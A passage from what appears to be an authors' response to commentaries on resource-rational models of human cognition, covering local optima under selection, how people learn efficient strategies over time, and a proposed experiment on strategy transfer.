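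These results concern methods that must work for every possible set of situations, and particular cases can be much easier. With 30 situations and room for ten rules, the animal could keep adding whichever rule covers the most situations not yet covered. This takes little computation, and if some set of ten rules covers all 30 situations, it always covers at least 20 of them. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens in the situations left uncovered.

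Under natural selection, an animal also only has to do somewhat better than its competitors, not reach a fixed standard. Small improvements can add up, but they can also stop short of the best solution. In the case with six situations, an animal with the rules {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5} copes with five of them. Replacing either rule with one of the others never raises that number, so a process that kept only improvements would stop there, although a better pair exists.

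The proofs therefore show that we cannot assume people have the best strategies merely because evolution and learning have had time to find them, though people may still use their resources well. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect perfect strategies, but if the theory predicts only that people do fairly well, almost any result will fit unless the theory specifies how well.

Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that its problems tend to be solvable, though they admit that this is not yet an explanation. They also think it likely that evolution only partly determined how people choose actions and left them able to put together their own methods. This ability would help with login pages and other things that did not exist when human brains evolved. If so, much of the search for these methods has to happen within one lifetime.

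### How people learn to use their resources well, and how fast

Several commentators asked how this learning works. To recognise the best strategy for her surroundings, a person would have to know how often each kind of problem occurs there, and no amount of experience can make her certain of that. Her surroundings may also change before she finds out. Isaac Davis raises a similar difficulty in his criticism of theories of representation.

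Models also differ in how quickly they assume people adjust. Attention can shift within seconds when one object becomes more valuable than another, but many models of perception assume that the senses are adapted to the general statistics of the natural world, which change far more slowly. A strategy for choosing food might be nearly optimal over a lifetime of menus but poor for tonight's menu, so a researcher who doesn't specify the period can count a good fit to either one as a success.

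Development adds a further complication because a child's resources grow while she is learning. Suppose she learns to search for things one small area at a time because she can't keep a larger plan in mind. A few years later she could manage a better method, but the old one is now a habit that works well enough, and it is unclear what would prompt her to look for another.

Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a complete theory needs to explain how people learn to be resource-rational with limited resources. They also say their method is hard to apply while people are still adapting to a new environment, and to situations that seldom occur. People most need to generalise in those situations, and the learned policies that stop the regress of metareasoning are least reliable there.

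Work on strategy selection suggests that people choose more resource-rational strategies as they gain experience. If so, a model of this learning should predict the mistakes people make along the way. Someone who moves to a new environment should at first use strategies that would have been good in the old one, and should give them up sooner where they do more harm. To test this, an experimenter could measure how much time and effort each strategy takes, train two groups in different environments, and then give both the same new problems. The model would have to predict how the groups' first choices of strategy differ and how many problems it takes before they choose alike.
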